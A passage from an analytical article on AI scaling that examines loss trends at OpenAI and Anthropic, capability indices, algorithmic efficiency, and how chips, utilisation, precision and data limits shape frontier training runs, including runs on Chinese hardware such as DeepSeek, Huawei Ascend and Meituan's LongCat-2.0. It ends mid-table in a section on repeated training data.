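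A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token. For GPT-4o, that would hide an improvement of about 0.04, or two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. Correcting for it would reduce the ratio between the two slopes from about seven to between four and five. The tokenizer change came too early to have caused the break in 2026.

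### What loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures and calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises.

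The most important one for a forecaster is that loss misses the gains from RL. Kaplan's examples pair each model's pretraining loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's tiny improvement in loss would have added less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

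Kaplan's second reservation is that a developer can change the loss by changing the training setup or the test format. A forecaster should therefore check that both stayed the same before treating a small fall in loss as progress. The third reservation is that a regulatory limit on loss would push developers towards RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

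### Catching up or speeding up

The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in loss even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On his reading, improvement resumed at GPT-5.3. The flat stretch suggests an ordinary explanation for the steep fall that followed.

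gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated methods to chips it had not yet used for a larger pretraining run, perhaps in several steps. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

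Alternatively, research itself may have sped up, perhaps because AI now does some of it. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027. Faster research and catching up cannot be told apart from OpenAI's loss record, because both produce a steep fall in loss after a flat stretch.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. METR's two lines give an average fall in loss of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the autumn of 2026. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall at roughly that rate again once the backlog is gone. If research has sped up, the fall of 0.156 a year could continue. After one year the two forecasts differ by about 0.11, four times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's record gives some support to the catch-up explanation, since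 its loss had kept falling before 2026 and its break is less distinct. But its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which a backlog at OpenAI can't explain.

### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Benchmark scores did not accelerate anything like sevenfold. If a 0.028 fall in loss adds 10 ECI points, as with GPT-4.5, the old fall of 0.022 a year would add about 8 points a year, close to the 6 that Epoch AI found for models without a reasoning stage. The new fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56. The best ECI score actually rose by 6.3 points from GPT-5.3 Codex in early February 2026 to early August, or about 13 a year. The conversion from loss to ECI points comes from a single pair of models, but no plausible correction to it would bring 56 down to 13.

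METR also maintains its own capability index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Techkoll, neither ECI nor MCI shows a break when the loss does.

Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a December 5 note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that a model's score depends on the quality of the base model, which loss measures at least in part, and on how well the model uses additional output tokens. Both indices let models write at length before answering, so a developer can raise its scores by improving either the base model or its use of additional tokens. OpenAI's balance between the two has shifted over time.

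In the table above, o1 had the same base-model loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points more because it made better use of long answers. Such gains could have kept the index rising while the loss was flat. But for the index to keep rising at the same pace in 2026, the gains from longer answers must have slowed at about the time the loss began to fall faster. The published scores don't show whether this happened. A direct test would limit the models to the same small number of output tokens, which should make gains from better base models easier to see.

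Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight trend curves to early data on four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve forecast later data. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, and an index of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

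The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML V2, a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. We would expect this result if much of the speed-up came from letting models do more work on each task. But the evidence is weak, because WeirdML limits attempts and tools rather than output tokens, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

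### Developers that sped up at different times

An index of the best scores also combines the progress of different developers. A late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates them and attributes the 2024 acceleration mainly to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI beforehand, it then caught up and took the lead.

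Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check:

| Developer | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 20 |
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

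These rates depend heavily on the models chosen as endpoints, and uncertainty in the scores alone could change the last rate by about 5 points a year. The rates are consistent with nostalgebraist on the timing, and they show OpenAI making a jump before settling at a steady rate.

nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not simply be the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, a year later than at OpenAI. Many people attribute it instead to coding agents that help with AI research. But if the field had doubled its pace twice, the best scores would now be rising at four times the original rate, and they are not.

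A new class of larger model may also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph of AECI scores, which have recently risen by about 29 points a year. dprkay found that the points fit quite well with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against explaining the scores by a jump alone. dprkay guessed which of the graph's unnamed models belonged to the Mythos class, so the result mainly shows that the data fit more than one explanation.

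A forecaster can reasonably predict the field's best score a year from now by extending the ECI trend of about 14 points a year, but should not add the acceleration in OpenAI's loss to it. A forecast for a single developer depends more on whether that developer has already had its jump from large-scale RL. A developer that has not yet adopted large-scale RL may improve much faster than its record suggests, but only for a limited time.

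### Gains that grow with scale

Effective compute as defined above multiplies every run's compute by the same factor, whatever the run's size. Small-scale experiments suggest that this is too simple. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. A sixfold yearly gain would compound to a factor of about 47,000 over the same period.

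The gap arises partly because Patel and Han studied only public methods and pretraining, while the sixfold figure also reflects RL and whatever leading developers keep secret. They also think that small runs understate the value of better model design. Much research on model design has gone into making large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or using memory more efficiently, and a run of 10^19 FLOP hardly needs that. Their result on data may instead overstate the value of better data, because a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, whereas a large one may do well with almost anything useful.

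Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that some methods help only at large scale. Their main example is the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer.

The scaling formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the old method has a reducible loss of K₁/C^a₁ and the new one K₂/C^a₂. The efficiency gain m is the compute the old method would need to match the new one, divided by the compute the new one used:

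m = (K₁/K₂)^(1/a₁) × C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

If the two methods have equal exponents, the gain is the same at every compute scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. In this example, the design gives a gain of 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. Under the formula above, a small difference in exponents is enough to produce those gains, such as 0.178 for the old method and 0.198 for the new one. At 10^20 FLOP, the new method would lower the total loss by about half a per cent, which a planner could easily mistake for random variation between seeds. At 10^19 FLOP, it would do slightly worse than the old one.

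### How developers measure their own progress

Davidson asks whether AI that automates AI research could cause runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends partly on how quickly algorithms improve for a given amount of research effort. If past gains came partly from using new methods on ever larger runs, those gains overstate what researchers could achieve with compute held constant.

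He concludes that the overstatement is probably small because of how he thinks developers measure their gains. In his invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It estimates from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

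The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. The 2025 curve also includes whatever earlier methods gain from a larger run, so the company does not count those gains again as new progress. Davidson guesses that companies measure every few months, which would make the bias smaller still. These limits on the bias don't apply to a historian who compares methods ten years apart, a period in which training runs grew many thousandfold.

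This argument is sound for one kind of measurement, but it relies on a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would show whether the guess is right. The argument also applies to a company that scales up in small steps. A developer that applies a gain reported at 10^26 FLOP to its own run at 10^24 is comparing runs 100 times apart in compute, and the bias can be large.

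### Planning with smaller runs

With the exponents from Davidson's illustration, the new method multiplies effective compute by 5.2 at 10^26 FLOP but only by 3.1 at 10^24. If two developers training at these two scales both adopt it, the hundredfold gap in their training compute becomes a gap of about 170 times in effective compute. Several methods of this kind would widen the gap further. A developer limited to smaller runs should therefore treat the sixfold figure, which describes progress on a public index, as optimistic for its own pretraining until it has measured its own gain.

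A developer can separate the two effects by training last year's recipe and this year's at three or more compute budgets, each at least several times the previous one, and tuning both recipes equally well. At each budget, it calculates m, how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. If m stays level, the developer can use a single multiplier. If m rises with compute, the developer should use the value at its planned scale and avoid rejecting a method just because it didn't help in the smallest pilot runs. Measurements of m will be noisy, because an error of less than 2% in the reducible loss is enough to shift m by 10%.

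Better data may be the more dependable gain at this scale. It accounted for most of the improvement in Patel and Han's small runs, and if they are right about capacity, careful data selection helps small models most. The budgets Kaplan describes are also encouraging because they show that a developer can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

However, finding the methods that make such a run possible takes many other runs, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Someone has to train at 10^25 FLOP to confirm that a method helps at that scale. A developer that cannot run that test has to rely on an extrapolation from its pilot runs or wait for a better-equipped developer to publish the result.

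## Working out what the available chips can deliver

A developer starts with a certain number of chips and a deadline, so before using a scaling law the planner has to estimate how much compute the chips will supply:

C = n × P × U × T

Here n is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, U is utilisation, and T is the training time in seconds. Technical papers often call utilisation MFU (model FLOPs utilisation).

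Suppose a developer wants 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation, each H100 supplies 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the developer needs about 29,000. A chip with a peak speed of 800 TFLOP/s and 30% utilisation supplies 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so the developer needs about 48,000. The second chip's peak speed is only 19% lower, but the job takes 65% more chips because utilisation is lower too.

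The assumed 800 TFLOP/s is a round number within the range that outside analysts give for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei has since released the Ascend 950, and it began renting clusters of the new chip to overseas customers on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A planner using the newer chip would need new figures for both peak speed and utilisation.

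If the second developer plans on 30% utilisation but achieves 20%, the run ends with a third less compute than planned. With the exponent of 0.178 from the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss is then about 7% higher than forecast. Uncertainty in the exponent caused an error of only about 5% in the earlier example with an extrapolation ratio of 100. For a developer new to its chips, utilisation may be the least reliable number in the forecast.

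### Checking the formula against DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published enough about one run to test the formula. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, or about 54 days.

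*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardware as the H800, a version of the H100 that complies with US export rules. The H800 has slower links between chips and is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. The paper reports a measured 432 TFLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 43.73%, which implies a peak of 988 TFLOP/s, the same as the H100's.

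DeepSeek puts the training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, so 14.8 trillion tokens take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counted the same way, each chip ran at 385 TFLOP/s, and 2.664 million GPU-hours at that speed give the same total. The figures agree so closely that either the cluster lost hardly any time to breakdowns, or DeepSeek calculated the GPU-hours from the measured speed and left out stoppages.

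The speed is 385 TFLOP/s on one count and 432 on another because researchers disagree about which operations to include in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. The simple approximation C ≈ 6ND leaves attention between tokens out altogether. For the same run at the same speed, this gives three different utilisations:

| Operations counted | Per token | Utilisation |
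|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter | 222 billion | 34.6% |
| Also attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 38.9% |
| Also attention to later tokens, which the model ignores | 280 billion | 43.7% |

A planner who uses the 43.7% figure and calculates the required compute as 6ND will overestimate the number of tokens the cluster can process by 26%.

DeepSeek calculated these percentages from the chip's 16-bit peak, although it did much of the training arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip can run up to twice as fast. A developer whose chips don't support FP8 should not expect to reach 40% by copying DeepSeek's methods.

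Tokens per second is a safer comparison when two models are alike. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and nearly the same layout as DeepSeek-V3. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that about 6,000 Ascend chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 240 per chip. Each of DeepSeek's H800s processed about 1,540. Huawei's utilisation was 30.0%, which explains only a small part of this sixfold gap. Most of the gap probably comes from the lower peak speed of the Ascend 910B, the older chip Huawei designed the model for, though longer training sequences would also add operations per token.

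### How links, memory and failures reduce the supply

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide the work, and the chips then spend part of their time exchanging results. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its output to the next group. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different text and combine their updates. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token also has to travel to the chips that hold its "experts", the parts of the network that will process it.

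The H800, the export version of Nvidia's H100, made these exchanges slower because its links within a server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek therefore trained without tensor parallelism, which depends most on fast links, and scheduled most communication to happen during computation. Even so, communication occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. The pipeline also left the chips idle for 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step.

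Chips can spend much of their time communicating even when the links between them are fast, because of how the model is divided. Researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on a Huawei system with fast links between its Ascend 910C chips. According to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), communication took 52.2% of the chips' working time with the open-source settings the researchers started from. Traffic to and from the model's experts accounted for only 15% of that communication time. Nearly all the rest came from the way the researchers had first divided the model, which they could change.

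Limited memory can also lower utilisation by forcing chips to repeat calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the model and the optimiser's records. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters then needs 25.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 400 processors with 64 gigabytes each. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up more memory. If these don't fit, the developer can discard them and compute them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, so the chips do a third more arithmetic for the same progress. Utilisation falls because the formula counts only the usual six.

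A developer can avoid much of this repetition by keeping the results that are slow to recompute but take little space to store. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom's engineers did this for Xing 4, a model with 285 billion parameters. In a test on 1,024 Ascend processors with very long texts, the method cut the time per training step from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds.

Failures waste a larger share of a run's time as the number of chips grows, because one broken chip can stop the whole run. Suppose each chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average and the run loses six minutes to each failure. A cluster of 29,000 chips has a failure every 1.7 hours and loses about 6% of its time. With 48,000 chips, there is a failure about every hour and the loss is nearly 10%. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek also warn of silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers that its error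 checks miss. This can damage the model as well as waste time.

### How much better software is worth

The Shenzhen researchers raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22% on the same kind of chip by dividing the model differently, coordinating the AI chips better with the ordinary processors that feed them, and rewriting the slowest pieces of low-level code. For the run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, on chips of 800 TFLOP/s, the same improvement would reduce the chips needed from about 124,000 to 42,000. A developer with a fixed number of chips would get 2.9 times the compute, which would cut the reducible loss by about 17%.

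Those figures come from further training of a finished model, and a pretraining run on tens of thousands of chips may not match them. But Huawei made a smaller gain of the same kind in pretraining, from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000. It has since released its training code for a newer model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026), so other Ascend users can now start from that code.

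New model designs can undo some of this work. DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. This saves much arithmetic, but sparse attention still took about a quarter of the computing time on the Ascend 910C. The vector units, which do part of the sparse attention computation, were busy less than a tenth of the time while the chip fetched scattered data from memory. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept its units busy more than 90% of the time. A planner who counts only operations would expect such a model to train faster than it does.

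### The limit on useful batch size

The batch is the text a model processes between updates. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured, DeepSeek's batch was about 63 million tokens, or 31,000 tokens per chip. Across 48,000 chips, the same batch would leave each chip with about 1,300 tokens, less than a third of one training sequence. More chips would then have to either share sequences, which takes more communication, or wait for one another.

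The waiting is easy to calculate for a simple pipeline. If the model has p stages and each batch passes through in m portions, the chips are idle for a share of the time equal to

(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With 4 stages and 8 portions, the chips are idle 3/11 of the time, or 27%. If a developer uses 1.6 times as many chips and spreads the same batch over 1.6 times as many copies of the model, each copy gets only 5 portions and the chips are idle 37.5% of the time. The job then takes 16% more chip-hours.

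Increasing the batch by 1.6 times would restore the 8 portions, but very large batches make less use of each token. Kaplan and colleagues used the approximation that the text needed to reach a given loss is proportional to

1 + B/B_crit

where B is the batch size and B_crit is a critical value that depends on the loss. If the original batch was a quarter of B_crit, the larger one needs 12% more text. The developer loses about as much either way.

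Better scheduling reduces this trade-off. Huawei gave each group of chips two separate blocks of layers instead of one, which cut the idle share from 19.0% to 10.5%. China Telecom removed the pipeline and divided the stored parameters among nearby chips instead. This made training 14.5% faster on the 1,024 processors.

### Forecasting utilisation

A small trial can give a misleading utilisation figure for the same reason that tiny pilot runs can give a misleading loss. China Telecom found that background tasks on its ordinary processors were delaying the AI chips. Fixing this raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips but by 5–10% on 8,192, where one late chip holds up many more. It is therefore better to measure speed at several cluster sizes, up to the largest available, and extrapolate the trend.

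Huawei estimated speeds by simulation, which let it compare about 10,000 model designs without building them. The simulated times were consistently too short. A small model on 128 chips took 3.40 seconds per pass, 12% longer than the simulated 3.03, and the full model on about 6,000 chips took 17.20 seconds, 11% longer than the simulated 15.49. The two errors are similar enough for a planner to correct for them, although Huawei simulated the full model only after training it.

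### When the hardware changes the scaling law

None of these losses in throughput changes the scaling law. A training recipe that reaches a loss of 2.00 on H100s should also reach 2.00 on Ascends, but after more chip-hours. Small differences remain because chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders, but in a correct set-up these should be no larger than the differences between random seeds. Software errors can cause larger differences. China Telecom systematically checked the accuracy of its calculations before training models with over a trillion parameters on Ascend, according to the *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). To check for such errors, a developer that moves to new chips can repeat one or two old pilot runs on them and compare the losses.

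Developers with weaker chips often change the recipe to suit the hardware, however, and a new recipe needs its own fit. Most of the problems described so far allow either kind of response:

| Limit | Response that changes only the cost | Response that changes the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow arithmetic | Use more chips or more time | Train at lower precision |
| Slow links | Communicate during computation | Restrict which experts a token can reach |
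| Little memory | Recompute intermediate results | Use fewer experts |
| Too many chips for the batch | Accept idle time | Enlarge the batch |
| Overloaded experts | Move experts between chips | Skip some tokens |

In each layer, DeepSeek's model has 256 experts spread over eight servers and sends each token to eight experts. Traffic between servers was about four times slower than traffic within them, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. This reduces communication, but tokens can't always go to the experts that would otherwise be chosen, so a scaling law fitted without the limit describes a slightly different model.

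Huawei measured how skipping tokens affects the loss. When too many tokens choose the same expert, some systems let the surplus bypass it so that the other chips don't have to wait. In tests on a model with 20 billion parameters, this raised the loss by about 0.008 with 64 experts and about 0.017 with 256. At Gopher's budget, making up for an increase of 0.017 would take about three-quarters more compute. The full-size model would also have skipped more tokens than the small one, 8% instead of 6%. Huawei decided to process every token.

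Limited memory can affect the loss through a software default. Many developers add a penalty to the training objective to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and common software calculates it separately for each small portion of the batch. When memory is short, a chip may have room for only one sequence at a time. The penalty then pushes every sequence to use the experts evenly, even one that contains only computer code. In Huawei's tests, a stronger penalty raised the loss. Huawei avoided this by balancing the load over a group of chips.

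The number of experts also changes the scaling law. With the same number of active parameters, Huawei's test model reached a clearly lower loss with 256 experts than with 64 or 128, while 512 brought little further gain. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters without much change in compute per token, so a formula with a single parameter count N no longer fits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter to all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. It takes this and a good estimate of the GPU-hours as evidence that the design follows earlier scaling laws. But DeepSeek-V3 used 400 tokens per active parameter, and Chinchilla's experiments included no mixture-of-experts models that could show which count to use, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

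### What lower precision costs

Of the possible changes to the training recipe, lowering numerical precision can speed up training the most. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they take, and many chips can then do twice as many operations per second.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) adds numerical precision to the scaling law. In its formula, a model trained with fewer bits per number performs like one with fewer parameters. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to 465 runs with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and estimated that about 7 or 8 bits would give the best result for a fixed training budget.

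DeepSeek soon tested 8-bit training on a far larger scale with DeepSeek-V3. Zhao and colleagues first compared FP8 with BF16 on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss in accuracy of less than 0.25%. If that refers to the total training loss, it could be equivalent to losing as much as 19% of the compute at Gopher's budget. FP8 would still be worthwhile if it nearly doubled the speed. But DeepSeek trained the full model only once, in FP8, so we can't compare it with a 16-bit version to check whether the gap stayed as small.

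The result also depends on details of the chip. The H800 keeps only 13 fraction bits when it adds up FP8 products. This can make training large models unstable, and DeepSeek had to work around it. Another maker's 8-bit format may behave differently, so a planner should run the pilots in the same format as the full run, and preferably on the same chips.

DeepSeek has since used 4-bit precision in post-training, where the model learns to tolerate the rounding (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. It isn't evidence that a developer could pretrain in 4 bits and keep the same scaling curve.

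### Which models developers have trained on Chinese chips

Reports that a model "runs on Chinese chips" often refer only to inference, which is much easier than training. In early June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. Two weeks later, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on domestic chips.

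Less prominent models had been, though. China Telecom trained an early TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved the next generation to a cluster of up to about 8,000 Ascend chips, as it explains in the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). The main runs with published details are these:

| Model | Training stages | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 38.9% or 43.7%, depending on the count |
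| Pangu Ultra MoE | All | About 6,000 Huawei Ascends | 30.0% |
| Xing 4, 285 billion parameters | Pretraining | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Only relative gains reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Shenzhen version | Further training of the finished model | Ascend 910Cs | 34.2% |
| LongCat-2.0 | All | Over 50,000 Chinese chips, make undisclosed | No figure on the model card |

It is easy to confuse post-training with pretraining, which takes far more compute. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that, according to Shenzhen's government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips handled the post-training. The team updated every parameter, but it started from a model DeepSeek had already pretrained.

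LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, is the most important case. Meituan released it on June 30, two weeks after Shen's article. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model so far to complete its full training on Chinese-made chips. Meituan described it as the first trillion-parameter model trained and run on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips, as quoted in The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. The cluster size matters to that claim because China Telecom had already reported a trillion-parameter model on Ascend in 2025.

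Meituan evidently got a strong result from LongCat-2.0 despite using weaker chips. According to the *LongCat-2.0* model card, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and Meituan pretrained it on more than 35 trillion tokens without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, in Meituan's own evaluation. The card lists scores of 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

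Meituan has not named the chip. Many people assume it is the Ascend 910C based on clues such as the memory size and network speed, according to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*.

It is also unclear how efficiently the cluster ran. By the 6ND formula, pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the run in the worked example. Assuming a peak of 800 TFLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation, that is about 12 million chip-hours, or 490,000 chip-days. Meituan's current model card gives "millions of accelerator-days", but a copy from June 30 gives "accelerator-hours". Hours are plausible if "millions" means about 12 million. If days are correct and the total was only 2 million, each chip averaged 58 TFLOP/s, about 7% of the assumed peak.

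A developer following Meituan would need about 48,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days on the first reading, and about 200,000 on the second. The second figure may be too high, because Meituan could be counting the two processors inside each chip separately or including experiments, and training on very long texts takes operations that 6ND leaves out. LongCat-2.0 proves that such a run is possible, but it gives little basis for estimating how many chips one needs until Meituan publishes the number of chips it used, the dates and the speed.

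More evidence may come soon. China Telecom is now training larger Xing 4 models, with over a trillion parameters, on Ascend chips. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Ascend too, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures before, and a run on Ascend could be compared directly with its H800 results.

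### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek's technical report gives the cost of training V3 as $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. This is 2.788 million GPU-hours, for pretraining and all later training, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The compute used for those experiments counts toward the total needed for the final result. DeepSeek tested each new technique on small models and then briefly on large ones before combining them all in a single full run. The FP8 comparison alone involved a model with 230 billion parameters, about a third the size of V3. Without such tests, DeepSeek could not have known that one attempt would be enough. Fitting a scaling law takes further compute for pilot runs, many of which only tune the settings.

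A developer also pays for chips while no final run is under way. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, 2,048 H800s cost about $36 million a year, and training V3 took only 57 days. Salaries, data and failed attempts add to the cost.

For planning, the simplest correction is to set aside a share s of the compute for experiments before applying the supply formula:

C = (1 − s) × n × P × U × T

If the developer with 48,000 chips reserves half of them for research throughout, the run of 10^26 FLOP takes 200 days instead of 100.

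## Correcting the forecast for limited data

A developer with enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run may still not have enough text. The run needs about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, or about 82 trillion at DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter. The larger figure is more than twice what Meituan used for LongCat-2.0.

The basic scaling law assumes that the model sees each training token once and that the training text comes from the same source as the text used in the pilot runs. A developer that runs short of such text has to repeat it, add text of another kind or have a model write more. The term B/D^β then no longer describes how much an extra token reduces the loss.

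### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that public human-written text could provide about 300 trillion training tokens, counting only text good enough for training and allowing for several passes over it. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On the trends of the time, language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's rule recommends.

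The estimate dates from June 2024, but papers from 2026 still rely on it. LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion tokens are about 12% of the central figure, so the total stock does not yet limit a developer of that size. Developers reach the limit much sooner in specialised fields and less common languages.

Demand for text is also growing faster than supply. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's rule, the text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so the amount needed doubles every year. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses the same rule and predicts that web text would cover only about a tenth of what a frontier run with 100 times the compute would need.

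### How repeated text loses value

The standard correction for repeated text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters and replaced the token count D in Chinchilla's formula with an effective count:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) derives the formula by assuming that each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, which is about 6% when R* is 15. At that value, the text is never worth more than about 16 times U in unique tokens, however often the developer repeats it.

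The table compares 4 and 40 passes. The last row uses the exponent of 0.3658 from the re-fitted Chinchilla formula.

| | 4 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 4 U | 40 U |
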